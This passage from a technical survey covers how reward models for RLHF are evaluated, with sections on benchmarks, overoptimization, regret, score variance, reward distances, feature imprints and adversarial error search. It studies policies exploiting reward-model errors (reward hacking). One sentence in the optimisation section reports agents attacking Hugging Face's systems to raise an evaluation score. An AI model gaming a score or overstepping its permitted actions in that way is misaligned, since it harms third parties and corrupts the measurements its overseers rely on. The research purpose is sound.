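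The best model that Malik and colleagues list, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averages 84.1%. It gets 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, averages 79.5% and has the highest mathematics score, 89.8%. Leading models typically score at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also correlate less strongly for other developers' models than for those the researchers trained themselves, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

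The benchmark's standards are also imperfect. If the two language models used to judge factuality make the same factual error, a reward model that repeats it gets credit.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that does not use AI judges. The first part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, each with 32 responses that programs marked as correct or incorrect. All the responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so the errors arose naturally.

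The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the human votes, and a panel of language-model judges agreed with 68.6%. Nobody knows how close this is to the highest possible agreement, because estimating that would take several votes on each pair. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, Athene-RM-70B chose the correct one 69% of the time. A baseline rule that always prefers the longer response chose correctly 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on code, so rewarding length would be harmful on code.

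Comparing how well a reward model predicts votes with how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones can help distinguish a wrong target from a poor fit. If it predicts votes well but often scores incorrect answers higher, it may have accurately learned the preferences of voters who couldn't check the answers. If it does badly on both, it probably has some other fault as well.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

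Developers want a reward model that produces a good policy, but a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark score and policy quality the "proxy gap".

Frick and colleagues measured this by training nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. They then trained the copy to prefer the higher-scoring responses, using direct preference optimisation. Finally, they put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

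The untrained model was rated 1178. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached 1216, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55% against the untrained model. Four of the nine policies, including one trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, ended slightly below 1178, although the differences were within the margin of error.

Accuracy on individual votes best predicted the policies' ratings. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 language models barely predicted them, even though the best reward models reproduced that ranking closely. A policy learns from differences between individual responses, and averaging over thousands of votes hides errors in those differences. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively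 with the ratings.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the final ratings. With nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many metrics, so the best one probably looks better than it would on new models. Several of the researchers had helped to build the Athene models, which finished first and second.

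Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models with a method that takes less compute. A language model generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly generates responses and adjusts the policy according to their scores. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies that averaged around 60. However, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, because they had started from a different language model than the policy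 or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

Selecting from 16 responses tests a reward model on text that a fixed language model already writes. PPO moves the policy towards other responses, which may be unlike anything in the benchmark.

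Three papers from 2026 claim to predict downstream results better. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-$N$ and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. *PRMB*, a benchmark for counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-$N$ results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The significance levels imply a sample of only nine reward models, so the difference means little. *PRMB* also judges the selected responses by how closely their wording matches counsellors' answers, which is a weak measure of good counselling.

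*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On HelpSteer3, a preference data set, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also took the reasons into account correlated at 0.95. Scoring the reasons is a promising way to find models that are right for the wrong reasons, which happens when training selects the wrong function among those that fit the labels. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much.

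### What optimisation adds

A reward model's errors matter more once a policy optimises its scores, because the highest-scoring responses tend to be ones that the model overrates. Suppose each learned score is the true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 above average, but half of that is error, so its true value is only about 1.25 above average. True quality falls only when the highest-scoring responses are worse than average, as with the robot arm that earned a high learned reward by spinning instead of reaching its target.

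In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured what happens as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

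Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, which measures how far the policy has moved. The gold score followed simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate falls, so the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where $d^2$ is about $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score is 0.99 for the best of 16 responses, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000.

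Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy worked much like stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that policy.

In this experiment the gold model is the target by construction, so the fall in its score can reveal faults in the data, the hypothesis class or the choice among fitting functions, but not a mismatch between the labels and what people want. Results of tests against an outside standard can also reflect that mismatch. Frick and colleagues plotted how often the answers each reward model ranked highest were correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. On coding problems, where programs checked the answers, the answers that many reward models ranked highest began to get worse as the number of candidates increased.

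Malik and colleagues' PPO results don't show such a decline, but the researchers report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, which would hide any later fall in quality.

The same problem arises with scores that are not learned from labels. Formenti and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a high score in an internal evaluation. Better preference labels would not have prevented this, because the problem was what the agents could do to get the score.

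### Low average error, bad policy

A reward model can have a very low average error and still lead to a disastrous policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a poor answer worth 0 half the time, a dangerous answer worth −10 once in 10,000 responses, and a good answer worth 1 the rest of the time. The reward model scores the poor and good answers exactly right but gives the dangerous one a 5. Its average error is $15/10{,}000=0.0015$, and it ranks more than 99.9% of randomly drawn pairs correctly.

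The table shows what happens when a policy maximises the learned score minus the usual penalty with strength $\tau$.

| Policy | Share of dangerous answers | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\tau=1$ | 0.8% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 34% | 2.30 | −2.87 |
| $\tau=0.25$ | 99.9% | 5.00 | −9.99 |

With a strong penalty, training improves the policy despite the error. Halving the penalty makes the policy much worse than the starting policy, while the learned score more than doubles.

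*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) relates a reward model's average error to regret, the amount by which a policy's true value falls short of the best achievable. It proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret if the data distribution gives every possibility some weight. But for any fixed error above zero, however small, there are data distributions for which a reward model with that error allows a policy with high regret. The paper shows that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy.

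The example shows both halves of the theorem. For the dangerous answer to score as high as the good one, the reward model's estimate of the difference between them must be off by 11 points. The average error is smallest when the whole error falls on the dangerous answer, and it is then 0.0011. An average error below 0.0011 therefore rules out this mistake. If the dangerous answer came up once in a billion responses, the average error would have to be below 0.000000011 to rule it out. Most long texts are far rarer than that, so the guarantee is of little practical use for language models.

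The mistake comes from too little data on the dangerous answer, or from the way training extends the scores to cases that are rare in the data. Ordinary held-out pairs will almost never expose it, because they contain the dangerous answer as rarely as the training data do. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in a test, so it would show the gap if the test included such answers. But developers don't know in advance which answers the policy will move towards.

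### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still work poorly for training a policy. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that the variance of its scores on the policy's own responses matters as well as its accuracy.

If the policy can adjust each response's probability separately, through a number that it exponentiates and normalises, the rate at which policy-gradient training raises that number is

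$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of response $a$ and $\bar r$ is the average score under the current policy. When all the scores are close to the average, every adjustment is tiny. The length of the whole gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose that the policy writes a good, a middling and a bad response equally often. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which ranks all three pairs correctly. Another scores them 2, 0 and 1, which ranks only two pairs correctly because it puts the bad response above the middling one. Yet training the policy on the less accurate model initially raises the good response's probability 100 times as fast.

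Longer training doesn't fully make up for this if there is a penalty. With $\tau=0.05$, the penalty strength in Malik and colleagues' main PPO experiments, the best policy under the accurate model writes the good response 40% of the time, while the best policy under the inaccurate model almost always writes it.

Multiplying all the accurate model's scores by 100 would solve the problem here. Doing the same for a model whose scores are flat only on the responses that the policy currently writes would be riskier, because it would also magnify any errors elsewhere. Variance depends on the policy too, so one policy may learn quickly from a reward model while another learns slowly from the same model. Developers can measure variance without labels by scoring a sample of the policy's responses. Low variance suggests that learning will be slow, but it isn't evidence about whether the target is right,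 and high variance may come from errors.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If researchers know the intended reward function, as they do in simulations, they can compare it with the learned one directly. Simple subtraction is misleading, since adding a constant to the scores or doubling them all leaves the best response the same. Gleave and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that first removes differences of this kind, including potential shaping. For single responses to one prompt, it reduces to

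$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10, 12, 14 have a distance of 0. Reversing the order of one set gives a distance of 1, and scores of 0, 1, 2 and 0, 2, 1 have a distance of 0.5.

The correlation depends on how much weight each response gets. In the example with the dangerous answer, the true values are 0, 1 and −10 and the learned scores are 0, 1 and 5. If we weight the three answers by how often the reference policy gives them, the distance is 0.15. With equal weights it is 0.99, close to the maximum. A distance calculated on ordinary responses can therefore miss the same rare error that held-out accuracy misses.

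Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that bound the worst-case regret from both above and below. A small distance guarantees that optimising the learned reward can't lead to high regret in the given environment, and a large one means that it could.

The distance between a reward model and the intended reward can reflect faults in the learning target, the data, the hypothesis class or the choice among fits, but it doesn't separate them. For human preferences, nobody has the intended reward function in a form that a program can evaluate. Developers can still measure the distance between two reward models trained on the same labels with different random starting points. A large distance shows that the labels and the training method left important scores undetermined.

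### Which features earn reward

Developers usually want to know which features of a response a reward model favors, and a single distance can't show that. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much various features add to a response's score. It studied an open reward model with 435 million parameters, comparing versions from before and after training on HH-RLHF, a data set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in the data set's 160,800 pairs as having or lacking each of 19 features. The model was intended to reward two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment.

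The researchers then fitted the scores with a linear regression,

$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_k\beta_k\,x_k(t)+\text{error},$$

where $x_k(t)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each prompt. The coefficient $\beta_k$, which they call the feature imprint, is the average difference in score between texts with and without the feature when the other measured features are the same.

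| Feature | Imprint before training on HH-RLHF | Imprint after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Before this training, the model scored harmless texts lower than harmful ones with otherwise similar features. Afterwards, it scored the harmless texts 2.09 points higher than the harmful ones, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 89% under the Bradley–Terry formula. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 69%.

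These coefficients are associations, so if eloquent answers also tend to be better in some way that none of the 19 features captures, the coefficient for eloquence will partly reflect that other quality. To test tone more directly, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Making the chosen response less positive and making the rejected one more positive each raised the odds of a new disagreement by a little over a tenth, so tone had a real but small effect.

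The reward model agreed with the human label on 74% of the pairs, so it disagreed on the other 26%, even though it had trained on them. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. On 8% of the pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the human label but the trained one did not.

Even a perfect reward model disagrees with the minority of annotators, so disagreeing with a label isn't always an error. GPT-4 Turbo favored neither response in 73% of the pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those that the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. Some of the labels on the wrongly ranked pairs may be mistakes, but the two models may also share a standard of helpfulness that the annotators didn't use.

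A feature imprint can show that a reward model rewards something undesirable, but not why. Running a similar regression on the labels could help narrow down the cause. If annotators favour eloquence as strongly as the reward model rewards it, the preference is part of the target. If the model rewards it more strongly, the cause lies in limited data, the hypothesis class or the choice among fitting functions. The method can only find features that researchers chose to measure.

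### Searching for errors

A search can find faults that nobody anticipated. Christian and colleagues could score every one-word answer, but there are far too many longer responses to score them all, so researchers train a policy to search for them. Formenti and colleagues describe Adv-RM, a 2025 method that trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores differently. The disagreement suggests that the high score may be an error.

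Formenti and colleagues searched for disagreement alone, without requiring a high score. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and used the variance of the five predictions as a warning sign. Another language model supplied the "true" preferences. The five models' average prediction was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of held-out comparisons with the least disagreement, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth with the most.

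The researchers then trained two policies against each other. One writes a response meant to keep the five models in agreement whatever it is compared with, and the other reads that response and writes an alternative meant to make them disagree. The researchers flagged any comparison on which the models disagreed more than they did on 90% of the untrained policies' comparisons. Of the trained policies' comparisons, 9.6% were both flagged and wrongly ranked, compared with 4.4% of the untrained policies' comparisons.

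This gain is per generated comparison, but labels usually cost much more than generated text. About 44% of the flagged comparisons from the untrained policies were errors, compared with 30% from the trained ones. A developer who can afford only a fixed number of new labels might therefore find more errors by generating many comparisons with untrained policies and labelling the flagged ones. Formenti and colleagues used small models and haven't yet tested whether correcting the errors makes a preference model more robust.

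Disagreement among models can reveal where there are too few data to settle a preference and where chance determines which of several well-fitting functions a model learns, but not where all the models make the same mistake. If annotators consistently prefer a convincing falsehood, five models trained on their labels will probably agree in preferring it too, and comparing them won't expose the error. The same happens if none of the models can represent the feature that matters.
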